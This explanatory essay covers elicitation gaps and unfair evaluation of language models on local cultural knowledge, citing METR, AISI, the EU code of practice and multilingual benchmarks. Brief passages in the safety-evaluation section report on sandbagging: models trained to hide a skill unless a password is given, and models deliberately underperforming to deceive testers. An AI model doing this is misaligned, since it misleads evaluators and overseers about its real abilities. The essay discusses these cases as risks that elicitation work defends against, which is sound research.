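# Language models that know more than they say unprompted: fair evaluation and the burden on non-Western users

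## What a model knows and what it says when asked plainly

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, takes in text (the prompt) and produces text in reply. The reply can depend on details of the prompt that the user never thought about. In *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, and it answered "orange". When they asked about pumpkins in Japan, it answered "green". Most pumpkins in Japan are green, whereas the common kind in English-speaking countries is orange. GPT-4o could therefore give the answer that fits Japan, but asking in Japanese was not enough to get it.

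People, too, can default to their own culture's answer when they know another. Japanese speakers of English often say "green" when asked in English what colour a pumpkin is, but the same people say "orange" when asked about pumpkins in America.

Default performance is how well a model does when asked plainly, without added context, examples or special instructions. Elicitation is work done after training to bring out a model's best performance, by writing better prompts, giving the model tools, letting it try repeatedly or training it further. Elicited performance is how well the model does after a stated amount of that work, and the elicitation gap is elicited performance minus default performance on the same tasks. If the pumpkin question were the whole test and the person asking lived in Osaka, GPT-4o's default score would be 0, its elicited score with "in Japan" added would be 1, and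 the gap would be 1.

A locale is a country or region whose laws, customs or facts determine the right answer to a question. An explicit prompt names the user's country or culture. An implicit prompt gives no clue to the user's country or culture except the language it is written in. The localization gap is how much better a model's answers fit a culture when prompts are explicit than when they are implicit. It is a special case of the elicitation gap in which the only elicitation is naming the country or culture. Cultural prompting means telling the model to answer for a named country or culture, or as a person from it.

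### Why the wording changes the answer

A language model predicts text by splitting the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computing from them a probability for every token that could come next. It picks one, adds it to the text and computes again. Including "in Japan" in a prompt about pumpkins changes these probabilities, so that "green" becomes a likelier continuation than "orange". The model computes this from the context rather than looking up Japanese pumpkins in a table.

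Most training text is in English, and pumpkins in English text are mostly orange. Models carry what they learn from English into other languages. Researchers who study models' internals disagree about whether the underlying concepts lean towards English or are independent of language, but either way, an association from English text can appear in a Japanese answer.

After the initial text-prediction stage, instruction tuning teaches a model to follow requests as an assistant. It also shapes how the model fills in what users leave out. Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026), in *Location Not Found*, point out that speakers normally omit whatever seems obvious, and to someone in Lyon it is obvious that "the emergency number" means the French one. An assistant asked for that number can guess a country, list the answers for several countries or ask which one the user means. Mor-Lan and colleagues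 compared models before and after instruction tuning and found that the tuned versions listed more answers per question and gave the American answer more often. They suspect that training for helpfulness encourages lists, and that these lists include the United States by default.

### Competence and performance

Linguists and psychologists have long separated what someone knows from what they do on a particular occasion. Noam Chomsky named these competence and performance. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, applies this distinction to machines and illustrates it with infants. Babies drop their favourite toys with no apparent concern that they will fall, which looks like ignorance of gravity. But they stare longer at an object floating without support than at one resting on a surface, as if the floating object had violated their expectations. Poor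 motor control may be all that made them look ignorant. Other failures do reflect missing knowledge, as when an English speaker who has never learned Mandarin cannot follow a Mandarin sentence.

To tell these cases apart, researchers can remove the obstacle and test again. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers do not learn to speak, but this may be because their vocal tracts are unsuited to speech, so researchers raised one with sign language. It learned some signs and short phrases but never acquired the grammar. Firestone treats that result as much better evidence of a real lack of linguistic ability than the failure to speak. Elicitation applies the same procedure to a language model. Success reveals hidden competence, and failure after a serious attempt makes it more credible that the competence is absent.

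Evaluators often fail to separate what a model knows from what it says when asked plainly. *Representation in large language models* (2025) observes that researchers tend to treat a good benchmark score as sufficient proof of competence and a bad one as proof that it is lacking. Comparisons with people can also be unfair to the model. Human participants may get instructions, practice trials and attention checks, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes, while the model gets only the question.

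*Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) argues that current models show no humanlike competence–performance distinction. People find sentences harder with each clause nested inside another, and linguists usually attribute this to limited working memory. According to the paper, there is no reason to expect that more time or memory would change how language models handle such sentences. This argument may be right about grammar, but it fits factual knowledge less well, because many newer models can work through intermediate steps before they answer. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) found that this extra computation recovers facts that the same model otherwise gets wrong. In any case, evaluators can use a weaker notion of competence than Chomsky's, in which a model knows a fact if it reliably gives the right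 answer under some reasonable prompt.

### How much the form of a question matters

The clearest sign that a model can perform below its competence is that its answer changes when only the form of the question changes. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) made one of the early measurements of this in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*. They took 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks and varied only the prompt's punctuation after labels such as "Passage", its capitalization and its spacing. For each task they tried ten layouts and subtracted the worst accuracy from the best. The median difference was 7.5 percentage points, and the largest was 76, with Meta's LLaMA-2-13B. The best layout often differed between models, so changing the layout could reverse a comparison between two of them.

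Those models are now outdated, and some of the effect in studies of this kind came from the scoring. Evaluators commonly either compared the probabilities the model gave to each answer option, ignoring its written reply, or searched the reply for an exact string. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, repeated such tests and had a second language model judge whether the replies meant the right thing. On a set of school science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 had ranged from 25 to 90 per cent across 12 prompt templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When the second model graded the replies, the standard deviation fell to half a point.

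A model's average accuracy can stay steady across different wordings while its answers to individual questions change. Hua and colleagues had people check a sample of the answers by hand, and the verdict was the same under all 12 templates for only 73 per cent of the questions. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested paraphrases of factual and mathematical questions on 13 models, of which GPT-4.1 and Qwen 3 are the newest. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, GPT-4.1 got 38.3 per cent right in the original wording and an average of 37.4 per cent right over the paraphrases. Yet across the models and question sets, up to 23 per cent of questions switched between right and wrong. Faghih and colleagues therefore report two further scores. Best-case accuracy counts a question if the model gets at least one wording right, and reliable accuracy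 counts it only if the model gets every wording right.

The evidence suggests that users can't rely on one good way of asking. In a master's thesis, *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, Sadrieh (2026) tested four smaller open models and found that the same template helped with some questions and hurt with others. The combination of a particular wording with a particular question accounted for 54 per cent of the variation on individual examples.

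For stronger models, the results depend heavily on the task. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, gave 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test to GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and other models that reason before answering. Changing the prompt made no meaningful difference. GPT-5 scored between 98.6 and 98.8 per cent whether it was asked plainly, cast as an expert instructor or told to reply with a single letter. But these questions contain all the information needed to answer them, and a score so close to perfect has little room to vary.

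Elsewhere the form of the prompt still matters a good deal:

- GPT-5.4 did badly on several legal classification tasks in *Confidently Wrong* (2026) when the prompt included worked examples in a standard format. On one of them it answered "yes" to 98.7 per cent of the items. Under a simpler prompt the figure was 45.5 per cent, close to the true share of about half.
- With long documents, Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, found that models including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash recalled facts almost perfectly up to roughly 64,000 to 128,000 tokens. Beyond that the layout began to count, and one model's accuracy differed by 48 points between layouts of the same facts.
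- Even text that the user never sees can have an effect. OpenAI's servers add the day's date to the prompt, and in *Dating the Model* (2026) the accuracy of GPT-5.1, with its reasoning switched off, varied by up to 4 per cent over one week on identical questions.

In nearly all of these tests, the competing prompts ask for the same thing, so any difference in the answers counts against the model. The two pumpkin prompts differ because "in Japan" adds information, and a model that changes its answer in response is behaving correctly. GPT-4o's error was in its first answer. The question was in Japanese, which already made Japan the most likely place, but GPT-4o answered as if the language gave no hint of this.

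### Three failures that look alike

A user who gets a wrong answer usually cannot see why it is wrong. At least three different things could have happened.

The model may lack the fact. A particular town's parking rules, for example, may have appeared in the training text too rarely for the model to learn them, or not at all. In that case, rewording the question will not help. The model needs more training or a source where it can look up the answer.

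A model may also have stored a fact but be unable to recall it when the question is worded a certain way. Calderon and colleagues call missing knowledge an empty shelf and failed recall a lost key. They count a fact as stored if the model can supply it when given the passage that preceded it in the original text, and as known only if the model can answer differently phrased questions about it, in both directions. For example, a model might be able to say that Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club but fail to answer which famous band played its first gig there. The strongest models had stored nearly all of the Wikipedia facts in the sample but could not recall many of them when asked directly. Rephrasing the question or giving the model time to reason can help it recall them.

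The remaining possibility is that the model has the fact and could retrieve it, but takes the question to be about another country. In one reply that Mor-Lan and colleagues collected, a model asked in French when the constitution was signed gave the date of the American one, 17 September 1787. They distinguish capabilities, or what a model can answer, from propensities, or what it takes the question to be about. A wrong-country assumption is probably the hardest of these failures for a user to catch, because the answer is fluent, specific and correct for another country.

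A correct answer does not always show which country a model assumed. A model asked in Indonesian for the legal drinking age may reply 21, which is correct for both Indonesia and the United States. The language of a question does not always identify the user's country either. If a Spanish speaker asks for the emergency number and the model replies 911, the answer is right in Mexico but wrong in Spain, where the number is 112. No single default works for both countries, but the model could ask which country the user is in.

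Naming the country in the prompt is the obvious test, but it only partly separates the three failures. If the answer is then correct, the model very likely had the fact. But the country's name both identifies the place the user means and gives the model another cue for recall. Mor-Lan and colleagues compare this kind of prompt to an oracle, because it resolves the ambiguity for the model and so hides what the model would have assumed.

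### What an evaluator can report

A model's score depends on which prompts the evaluator chooses. Prompts that name the country measure what the model can do for someone who knows to name it. The questions people actually type measure what most users get, though the resulting score may suggest that the model lacks facts it has. The gap between the two scores also matters to users because it adds to the user burden, which is the effort, time and money a user spends to get a usable answer, including noticing that an answer is wrong. Some evaluators would test models at their best and report elicited performance, while others would test them as people use them and report default performance. A third group would report both scores and the gap between them, and Veselovsky and colleagues recommend that the makers of multilingual benchmarks test both settings where they can. The choice among these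 positions depends on how large the gap is, whether the knowledge is really there, whether the extra work falls on non-Western users, and what it would take to close the gap.

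## The case for testing models at their best

The case for reporting elicited performance comes mainly from people who test models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone break into a computer network or make a biological weapon. Developers often cite such tests as grounds for releasing a model. A claim that a model cannot give dangerous help covers everyone who will use it, including the most skilled and persistent person with a motive to misuse it. If that person can get the help, the claim is false, however harmless the model's answers are to everyone else.

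The next premise is that such people will make an effort. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests advanced models, gave reasons in its 2024 guidelines for actively drawing out a model's abilities during testing. Once a developer releases a model widely, users may try many approaches, and an evaluator can hardly set an upper limit on what clever prompts and tools will achieve. Someone who steals the model, or downloads one that its developer has published, can also train it further. METR's last reason is that a developer could adjust a model to fail the particular tasks in a test while keeping most of the underlying ability, and drawing out that ability makes this harder to get away with. In *The Elicitation Game*, researchers trained models to hide a skill unless the prompt contained a password. Prompting sometimes brought the skill out, but fine-tuning (further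 training on a small set of examples) was more reliable.

If both premises hold, a low score from a weak attempt proves little, because the failure may come from a missing tool, a badly worded instruction or too few tries. A clear success does show that the model can do the task. If a model solves a task on one attempt in ten, an evaluator who tries once will probably record a failure. A user who tries thirty times has about a 96 per cent chance of at least one success if the attempts are independent, and can use that success if they can tell which answer works.

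Even an elicited score shows only the best a model did with a certain amount of work. It is a lower bound on what the model can do, because nobody can try everything. METR asks evaluators to declare only that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically. How much effort is enough depends on whose misuse the evaluator is worried about. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, uses elicitation to represent different kinds of attacker. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* distinguishes them by their technical skill, knowledge of the subject and available computing power.

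### METR's procedure

METR's guidelines are meant to produce a score that reflects what a model could do with a plausible amount of further work, without requiring the evaluator to do all of that work. The evaluator needs a development set of tasks for trying out improvements and a test set for the final score.

1. The evaluator starts with basic elicitation. This means making sure that the model has had training in following instructions and using tools, and placing it in a good scaffold, which is a program that lets a model take an action, see the result and continue. If several versions of the model or scaffold exist, the evaluator uses the one that performs best.
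2. The evaluator runs the model on the development set, reads what went wrong and sorts the failures. A spurious failure has little to do with the model's underlying ability, and an easy fix for it would work on almost any set of tasks. Examples are a refusal on ethical grounds and a bug that cuts off the instructions. A real failure has no obvious fix, as when the model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept. A trade-off has an easy fix that may cause trouble on other tasks. A model that checks every step may run out of its allowance of text, for instance, but checking less could produce mistakes elsewhere.
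3. The evaluator repairs the spurious failures and makes an honest attempt at the rest.
4. The evaluator scores the model on the test set. If spurious failures turn up here, the evaluator can fix the cause and run the task again, patch the problem and continue, or count the run as a success. Real failures stand.

The evaluator can patch trade-offs wherever they appear, or look for a fix on the development set and accept whatever failures remain in the test.

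The separate test set guards against improvements that work only on the tasks the evaluator practised on. METR treats a much higher score on the development set than on the test set as a warning sign. It also suggests having an outsider read the transcripts to check that the remaining failures should count against the model. No one may use discretion over reruns to lower the score, because a developer could otherwise make a dangerous model look safe.

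When METR published the guidelines, it had not yet run a full evaluation this way or confirmed by experiment that the types of failure behave as described. It called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only".

### Where a wrong-country answer would fall

METR wrote these guidelines for agents that carry out long tasks, so applying them to questions about a user's country is an inference. It rests on one item in METR's list of spurious failures, "incorrect assumptions about the context of the task". One of METR's examples is an agent that assumes a human is doing part of the work. The model that answered a question in French with the date of the American constitution also assumed the wrong context. By analogy, the evaluator would fix this before scoring, perhaps by adding a line that names the user's country, and would credit the model if it then gave the French date.

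METR's signs of a spurious failure fit this case only in part. One sign is that the same mistake recurs in the same direction, and wrong-country answers do lean towards the United States. Another is that an attentive person without special knowledge could spot and correct the mistake. This is less certain here, because a reader who knows neither date could easily miss it. A third is that the fix works for nearly all tasks. Telling the model that the user is in France works when every question comes from France. A general instruction to assume the largest country that speaks the language would help in Japanese but mislead a Spanish speaker in Madrid, so METR's scheme would probably treat this as a trade-off.

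The model will sometimes still answer wrongly after the evaluator names the country. If it lacks a fact that only this question requires, METR would count a real failure, because no single piece of text added to every prompt would supply all such facts. Under this procedure, missing knowledge would still lower the score, but wrong assumptions would not.

One argument for the repair is fairness. In cognitive science, experimenters try not to infer a lack of ability from a failure that their own procedure may have caused. Unclear instructions can hide an ability, much as poor motor control may have done with Firestone's infants. METR similarly blames the task when a model gets a low score after reasonably interpreting ambiguous instructions, or when people found the task easier because they relied on information the model did not have.

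A quiz question can be unfair to a model if it asks in French for the date of "the constitution" without naming a country. A contestant in Lyon knows which country she is in, while the model has only the language of the question to go by. If the model gives the American date, we can't fairly conclude that it doesn't know French history. But that still isn't a good answer, because the American constitution is hardly the most reasonable reading of a question in French.

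### How much elicitation adds

In an early experiment, METR tried to measure how much further training, better prompts and tools improved GPT-4's performance on 195 tasks, which ranged from programming and repairing servers to answering science questions. The version of GPT-4 trained only to predict text succeeded on 5 per cent of them. OpenAI's June 2023 release, which had also had instruction tuning and other post-training, reached 30 per cent in the same simple scaffold. METR then improved the prompts, added tools and trained a second model to choose the best of eight possible actions at each step. This raised the score to 38 per cent, but the increase from 30 per cent was not statistically significant.

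OpenAI's work before release therefore produced most of the gain, about as much as replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 did in METR's best scaffold. Ordinary ChatGPT users never used the untuned model. METR's own work raised the released model's score by about 8 points, and the true effect may have been zero.

METR said it might have overestimated the differences, since it had spent only a day or two on the untuned model and had chosen some tasks because an agent had already had some success with them. It might also have underestimated them, since it lacked full access to the model and left several obvious techniques untried. Set-up could also lower a score. Two publicly available agent programs, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct, did noticeably worse than METR's simple scaffold with the same model.

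AISI describes elicitation as "part science, part craft", with methods that often fail to carry over from one model or task to another. Its protocol is a checklist meant to make elicitation experiments comparable. Researchers following it set a baseline, choose a type of analysis and run a pilot study. They keep test data out of the development work and report failed attempts as well as successful ones. They also look for egregious failures, check that the model has suitable tools and try all the prompting techniques that might help.

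To explain why this matters, AISI cites gains "comparable to increasing training compute between five and twenty times". Training compute is the amount of calculation used to build a model. AISI names no source, but the figure closely resembles a result from Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. To compare techniques tested on different benchmarks, they converted each improvement into a compute-equivalent gain. If a technique makes a model built with compute C perform as well as a model built with a larger amount C′ performs without it, the gain is C′/C.

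Toolformer is a small model that its developers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3 on benchmarks of factual knowledge, mathematics and questions about dates, although GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train. The fine-tuning therefore improved results on these benchmarks by more than a 20-fold increase in training compute would have. Other techniques change only the prompt. Including a few solved examples improved results on one set of language tests as much as increasing training compute more than 26-fold, though the gain was smaller on others. Telling the model to think step by step was equivalent to a more than 9-fold increase on many benchmarks.

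Most of the techniques in the review had a gain above 5 and many were above 20, so AISI's range is a loose summary and 20 is not an upper limit. Davidson and colleagues worked only from other researchers' published results, could often calculate only a minimum gain, and did not have high confidence in each individual estimate. A gain on one benchmark also does not mean that the model has improved in general. OpenAI's early instruction tuning improved instruction following as much as increasing training compute more than 3,900 times, but it brought no gain on many other language tests. Fine-tuning typically took less than 1 per cent of the original training compute, while some techniques needed about a hundred times as much compute to produce each answer.

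These figures describe models from 2023 and earlier. Reasoning models now work through problems step by step without being told to, so part of what Davidson and colleagues counted as a gain from elicitation now appears by default.

### Whether newer training has shrunk the gap

Developers now train models extensively to reason and use tools by rewarding them for completing tasks. This training may already draw out most of what a model can do, leaving little for a skilled user to add. Results from software engineering partly support this view. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 compared the strongest model in a minimal scaffold with the strongest agent built by outside developers on SWE-bench, a benchmark of software problems. The difference was largest in late 2024, when better scaffolding raised the average success rate by almost 40 per cent, but the two were converging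 in the most recent tests. AISI cautioned that the benchmark may have become too easy to show a difference, or that developers may not yet have built good scaffolds for the newest models.

In February, METR (2026) checked whether its general-purpose scaffolds were holding models back. It compared them with Claude Code and Codex, the coding products that Anthropic and OpenAI had optimized for their own models. METR measured each model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model has a 50 per cent chance of completing. Neither product did significantly better than METR's scaffolds. When METR resampled its results to estimate the uncertainty, Claude Code came out ahead with Claude Opus 4.5 in 50.7 per cent of the samples, and Codex came out ahead with GPT-5 in 14.5 per cent. Giving Opus 4.5 four times as many tokens in Claude Code barely changed the result.

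*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) suggests the opposite. Starace ran five models in three scaffolds on general-assistant tasks that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Contrary to Starace's prediction before the experiment, the choice of scaffold did not matter less for more capable models. On the harder tasks, the difference in accuracy between a model's best and worst scaffolds was 28 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 6 for GPT-5.5.

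The 28-point figure excludes runs affected by a software fault. With those runs counted as wrong answers, the difference for Opus 4.7 is 14 points. Starace also ran every model with its reasoning mode off, and the simplest scaffold had different web tools from the other two, which may explain part of the effect. Even so, the experiment does not support the idea that the gap automatically closes as models improve.

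The gap also depends on how much computation a model may use while answering. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that larger token budgets substantially raised scores in cybersecurity, advanced mathematics and other fields, and that repeated attempts helped broadly. A test with a fixed budget can therefore understate the abilities of newer models more than those of older ones. Evaluators commonly raise the budget until the score levels off, but METR (2026) pointed out in July that this method gives no definite answer if the score never does.

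These findings can be reconciled. METR compared one competent scaffold with another and gave both a generous budget. Its result suggests that refining a scaffold adds little once the basics are in place, not that a bare prompt or a small budget would do as well. Wording and scaffolding probably make less difference than they once did on software tasks, where developers concentrate much of their training. The evidence for other kinds of work is thinner and more mixed. METR evaluators Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities they track are also becoming harder to measure.

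None of these experiments tested what a model assumes about the user's country. In Mor-Lan and colleagues' comparison, instruction tuning made those assumptions worse. A narrower gap in programming therefore gives no reason to expect a narrower gap in local facts.

### Company tests that fell short

Weak elicitation can lower a model's scores in developers' own safety tests. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) collects several cases. In one, Anthropic tested two versions of its Claude Sonnet model on part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering tasks. The older version, informally known as Sonnet 3.6, scored 0.21, and its successor, Sonnet 3.7, scored 0.24. METR had earlier obtained 0.51 from Sonnet 3.6 on the same tasks. The difference between the two evaluators' scores for Sonnet 3.6 was ten times the difference between the two models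 in Anthropic's test. Anthropic noted that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's, so elicitation may not account for all of the difference between evaluators.

Meta's case is clearer. The company concluded from its tests that a model lacked dangerous hacking abilities. When other researchers repeated some of the tests with better elicitation, the score on one set rose from 5 to 100 per cent. Stein-Perlman does not think the model was dangerous, but the low scores did not justify Meta's conclusion.

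The number of attempts can matter as much as the quality of the prompt. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research ability, then about 0.72 after recalculating to allow the model several attempts. Anthropic at one time planned to count a task as passed if the model succeeded once in ten tries, reasoning that a model that succeeds 10 per cent of the time can probably be improved to succeed far more often.

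Stein-Perlman calls these examples cherry-picked, so they cannot show how common the problem is. Companies publish too little about their methods for outsiders to compare them systematically. Even specialist evaluators depend partly on what developers tell them. When METR assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it relied on its own tests and on OpenAI's assertions about several matters, including elicitation.

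### What the EU's code of practice requires

European regulators have adopted much of the safety evaluators' argument. The EU's AI Act places extra obligations on providers of the most advanced general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice gives them one way to comply. The code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, published by the European Commission, requires signatories to use elicitation that is at least state of the art. They must also minimize the risks of under-elicitation and of a model deceiving its testers, for example by deliberately doing badly.

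The code sets two minimum standards for that work. The evaluators' elicitation must match what the relevant misusers could do and the provider's expected use of the model, including the tools and scaffolds in its products. Evaluation teams also need enough time, computing power and engineering support. The code gives 20 business days as a suitable minimum for most evaluations. The engineers' duties include finding bugs and refusals that would artificially lower a score, which METR would class as spurious failures.

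Providers may show that they comply with the Act in ways other than following the code, according to the *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology. The overview gave 2 August 2026 as the date from which the Commission could enforce the rules. The institute's *Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (November 2025) compared eight companies' published accounts of their tests with the code's section on elicitation. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind described methods such as giving models tools, allowing repeated attempts and testing versions trained not to refuse, though OpenAI did not always specify which method it had used in which test. The institute found no mention of elicitation from Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud, but those five may have done some without reporting it.

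The chapter covers large-scale risks, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks, loss of human control over AI, and mass manipulation. Its drafters expected it to apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. Requiring tests to match expected use makes them more realistic, but their purpose is still to estimate those risks. The chapter sets no standard for whether a model gives someone in Lyon the French emergency number.

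### Whether elicited scores flatter a product

When a test measures something useful, every extra attempt and every improvement to the prompt makes the product look better. A customer who asks once and takes the first reply gets little from a score that allowed many attempts, which is a good objection to using elicited scores in advertising. In a test for danger, the developer's incentive is reversed, because a high score is bad news and weak elicitation makes the model look safer than it is.

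Evaluators can limit the problem by reporting their elicitation method with the score and by testing on tasks that nobody used to tune the prompts. Even with both steps, an elicited score does not predict what ordinary users will get.

For local facts and customs, an elicited score still helps diagnose a model's errors. A model might answer 50 per cent of questions about France correctly when asked plainly in French, and 90 per cent when the prompt names France. Its developer would gain little by teaching it more facts about France. The larger problem is how the model decides which country a question is about, and a default score alone would not reveal that.

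The safety argument is harder to apply to everyday questions, because it depends on a determined user. If even one person in a million can extract instructions for a weapon, that may be enough to make a model dangerous. But a model is useless for looking up an emergency number if almost nobody can get the right one from it. People usually ask for the number only once, and those who get another country's number may have no reason to try again.

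## The case for testing models as people use them

The main argument for reporting default performance is that a score should tell people how well a product will work when they use it. Someone might ask a chatbot for the emergency number without naming their country. If an evaluator tests the same chatbot after adding the user's country, a few solved examples and a reminder to consider local customs, the score doesn't describe the service that person gets. Drivers similarly want a fuel consumption figure that reflects ordinary traffic rather than what a professional could achieve on a test track.

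Supporters of testing models as people use them can accept that the right prompt brings out knowledge missing from a model's usual answers. They argue that this knowledge is of little use to someone who would never write that prompt.

### Ecological validity

Psychologists call a test ecologically valid when its conditions are close enough to real life for its results to apply there. A memory test that uses lists of nonsense syllables may be precise and still predict poorly who will forget a doctor's appointment.

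Veselovsky and colleagues distinguish between explicit and implicit prompts. An explicit prompt, such as one that begins "I live in Turkey", measures capability, because it shows whether the model can give an answer that fits Turkey when told to. An implicit prompt, which doesn't mention the country, measures use, because people who chat with a model in Turkish are unlikely to start by saying where they live. Veselovsky and colleagues add that researchers often underestimate the difference between tests that help developers and tests that inform users.

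They cite the psychologist Egon Brunswik for the term "ecological validity," which he used more narrowly. He defined a cue's ecological validity as how reliably it indicates something that people cannot observe directly. For example, an object's apparent size is a cue to its distance. The language of a prompt is likewise a cue to the user's country. Japanese is a highly valid cue, while Spanish is a poor one.

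The implicit prompts are only partly realistic. Veselovsky and colleagues assumed that people leave out their country but did not measure how often they do. Their questions offered two options, such as whether George or Sergey is a common name "here", and few people ask a chatbot questions in that form. They found that adding a single local word, such as the name of a dish, a city or a currency, greatly reduced the gap between implicit and explicit prompts. Real questions probably contain such words quite often. Someone who asks in Turkish about a rent in lira reveals their country without meaning to. A prompt with every local clue removed may therefore make the model look worse than it is in ordinary use.

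### The oracle argument

Mor-Lan and colleagues compare naming the country in a question to an oracle, which in computer science is an imaginary device that supplies the answer to one part of a problem. To answer "What is the retirement age?" in Indonesian, a model has to infer which country the user means and then recall that country's rule. If the question already mentions Indonesia, a correct answer shows only that the model can recall the rule, but the user needs it to do both. In their view, a model that can recall the local rule but gives the American one is no more useful than a model that can't recall it.

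Evaluators have to measure capability and propensity differently. To test a capability, they need a question with a known right answer, asked as clearly as possible. To test a propensity, they need a question that leaves something open, and they record how the model resolves it.

LocQA, a benchmark by Mor-Lan and colleagues, is a propensity test. It has 44 questions in 12 languages on topics such as holidays, driving rules and electric plugs. The model receives only the question, and it answers in its own words. As a control, the researchers added a line such as "Locale: Mexico", which turned the same questions into a capability test.

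LocQA's questions are somewhat less realistic because they are designed to isolate the model's assumption about which country is meant. Its Hebrew translators had to use the general word for a parliament instead of "Knesset", the name of Israel's parliament, because the name would have revealed the country. An Israeli asking how many seats the parliament has would probably write "Knesset". LocQA is good evidence of what models assume when the language is their only clue, but its questions are not a sample of what people type.

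### How well-known benchmarks word their questions

The oracle argument is an objection only to benchmarks that name the country. Five widely used ones handle this differently:

- Chiu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *CulturalBench*, name the country or its people in the question. Their 1,696 questions cover 45 countries and regions, and one of them asks what Singaporeans usually use to reserve seats. (The answer is a packet of tissues.)
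- Myung, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *BLEnD*, started from templates such as "What is a common snack for preschool kids in your country?" and replaced "your country" with the country's name. For short-answer questions, they averaged the results of a direct prompt and one that told the model to act as a person from that country.
- In *NormAd*, a test of etiquette, the question itself contains no place names. Rao, Yerukola and colleagues (2024), in *NormAd*, tell a short story in English and ask whether a character behaved acceptably. They supply the country separately, or a rule of etiquette that settles the matter. Results without any context appear only in the appendices.
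- Romanou, Foroutan and colleagues (2024), in *INCLUDE*, collected questions from local school, professional and licensing exams in 44 languages. Their standard prompt does not add the country, although an exam question can mention a place itself.
- Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2024), in *Global MMLU*, provide a widely used set of English exam questions in 42 languages. Some of these questions name the United States and others take it for granted.

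The objection therefore applies most directly to CulturalBench and BLEnD, and to NormAd's main results. Myung and colleagues write in the BLEnD paper that a model should ideally follow local norms when it replies in a local language, unless the user specifies otherwise. BLEnD cannot test whether a model does this, because every question specifies the country.

The name of a country can even give away the answer. Chiu and colleagues tried a simple program that ignored the question and picked whichever of the four answer options was closest in meaning to the country's name. It scored 40 per cent, where random guessing would score 25. The list of options is also unrealistic help, since people rarely give a chatbot four answers to choose from. OpenAI's o1 scored almost 90 per cent when it could pick one option. When it had to judge each option true or false separately and get all four right,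 it scored about 61 per cent, compared with 92 per cent for people.

A model can be told the country and still not apply the local custom, however. On NormAd, the best models judged only 51 to 56 per cent of the stories correctly when the prompt named the country, while GPT-4 reached 87.6 per cent when the prompt stated the relevant rule. These models date from 2023 or earlier.

INCLUDE offers a direct check on the oracle argument, because Romanou and colleagues ran the test with and without a line that identified the region and asked the model to take its culture into account. Adding the line slightly reduced GPT-4o's accuracy, from 77.3 to 76.2 per cent, when it should have raised scores if the missing country had been lowering them. The most likely reason is that exam questions already contain plenty of clues in their subject matter and answer options, and the five solved examples in the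 prompt may have supplied more. Naming the country helps when the question doesn't already indicate it, which is more common with short everyday questions than with exam questions.

*INCLUDE-2.0* (Romanou, Grandury and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the benchmark, labels a question "region-conditional" if its correct answer changes with the country, as it does for speed limits and voting ages. The paper leaves these questions out of its analysis of missing knowledge because a wrong answer might only mean that the model assumed the wrong country. On these questions, Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored between 76 and 78 per cent in the original languages, and between 68 and 72 per cent in English translation. The models may use the language as a clue to the country, but accuracy also fell on questions that have the same answer everywhere, so the translations probably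 explain part of the drop.

Global MMLU has almost the opposite problem to an oracle. One of its accounting questions asks about the "Sales Article of the UCC", meaning the Uniform Commercial Code, a body of American commercial law, but never mentions the United States. A model that received this question in Swahili and answered according to Tanzanian law would be marked wrong. Singh and colleagues had people review 2,850 of the original English questions and found that 28 per cent required knowledge of a particular culture, region or dialect. Of the questions tied to Western culture, about 74 per cent concerned the United States. Developers who train their models to do well on translations of such tests may be rewarding them for assuming an American context, which LocQA counts as a bias.

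### Conversations as well as facts

All of these benchmarks score one reply to one question. *Culture is Everywhere* (Oh, Cha and colleagues, 2025) argues that this reduces culture to trivia, and that evaluators should also test how a model behaves in conversation. Korean, for example, has different levels of formality depending on the relationship between the speakers. A chatbot can get every fact right and still sound out of place if it opens with a casual "Good question!" One Korean user, who had thought of ChatGPT as an assistant, wrote on a public forum that they felt a bit offended when it suddenly began to reply informally.

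Oh and colleagues want evaluators to record how people from different backgrounds take turns, make requests and clear up misunderstandings, and to measure whether a model works equally well for all of these groups. They include tasks that most evaluators treat as culturally neutral, such as writing emails. A Korean email to a superior often begins with a remark about the season or the weather, so a model trained to write brisk English emails may do badly at writing one.

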